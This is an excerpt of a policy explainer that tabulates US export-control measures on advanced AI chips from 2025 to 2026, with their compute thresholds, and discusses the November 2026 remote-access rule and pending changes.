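| NVEU ceiling (2025 rule) | Each approved operator in one country | 633 million to 5.064 billion TPP (40,000 to 320,000 H100s) | Continuous, with a rising ceiling | Operators, twice a year |
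| Gulf authorizations (November 2025) | G42 and Humain | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each (133,000 H100s) | None announced | The two companies |
| China rule (January 2026) | Exports of each chip model to China and Macau | Half of the TPP shipped to US customers | Since the model's US launch | License applicants |
| Withdrawn draft (March 2026) | Each buyer | Stricter terms for larger orders, reportedly with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s | Never in force | Never in force |
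| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Data centers serving companies from China and other D:5 countries or Macau | 12 million TPP (760 H100s) without a license | Continuous | Suppliers and operators, when they apply for a license |
| Five-country requirement (November 2026) | Buyers without a US headquarters or parent | No published amount; each shipment needs a license | Continuous | License applicants; suppliers also report shipments to US companies |

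Of these measures, only the remote-access rule counts computing power by the customer who uses it. It is also the only one in force that a data center can violate without receiving any new chips.

BIS could still change the November 2026 rule, which is an interim final rule like the one it replaced. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP threshold and the method for adding up linked data centers to be important issues for the industry. Congress might act first. In early December 2026 it was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill.
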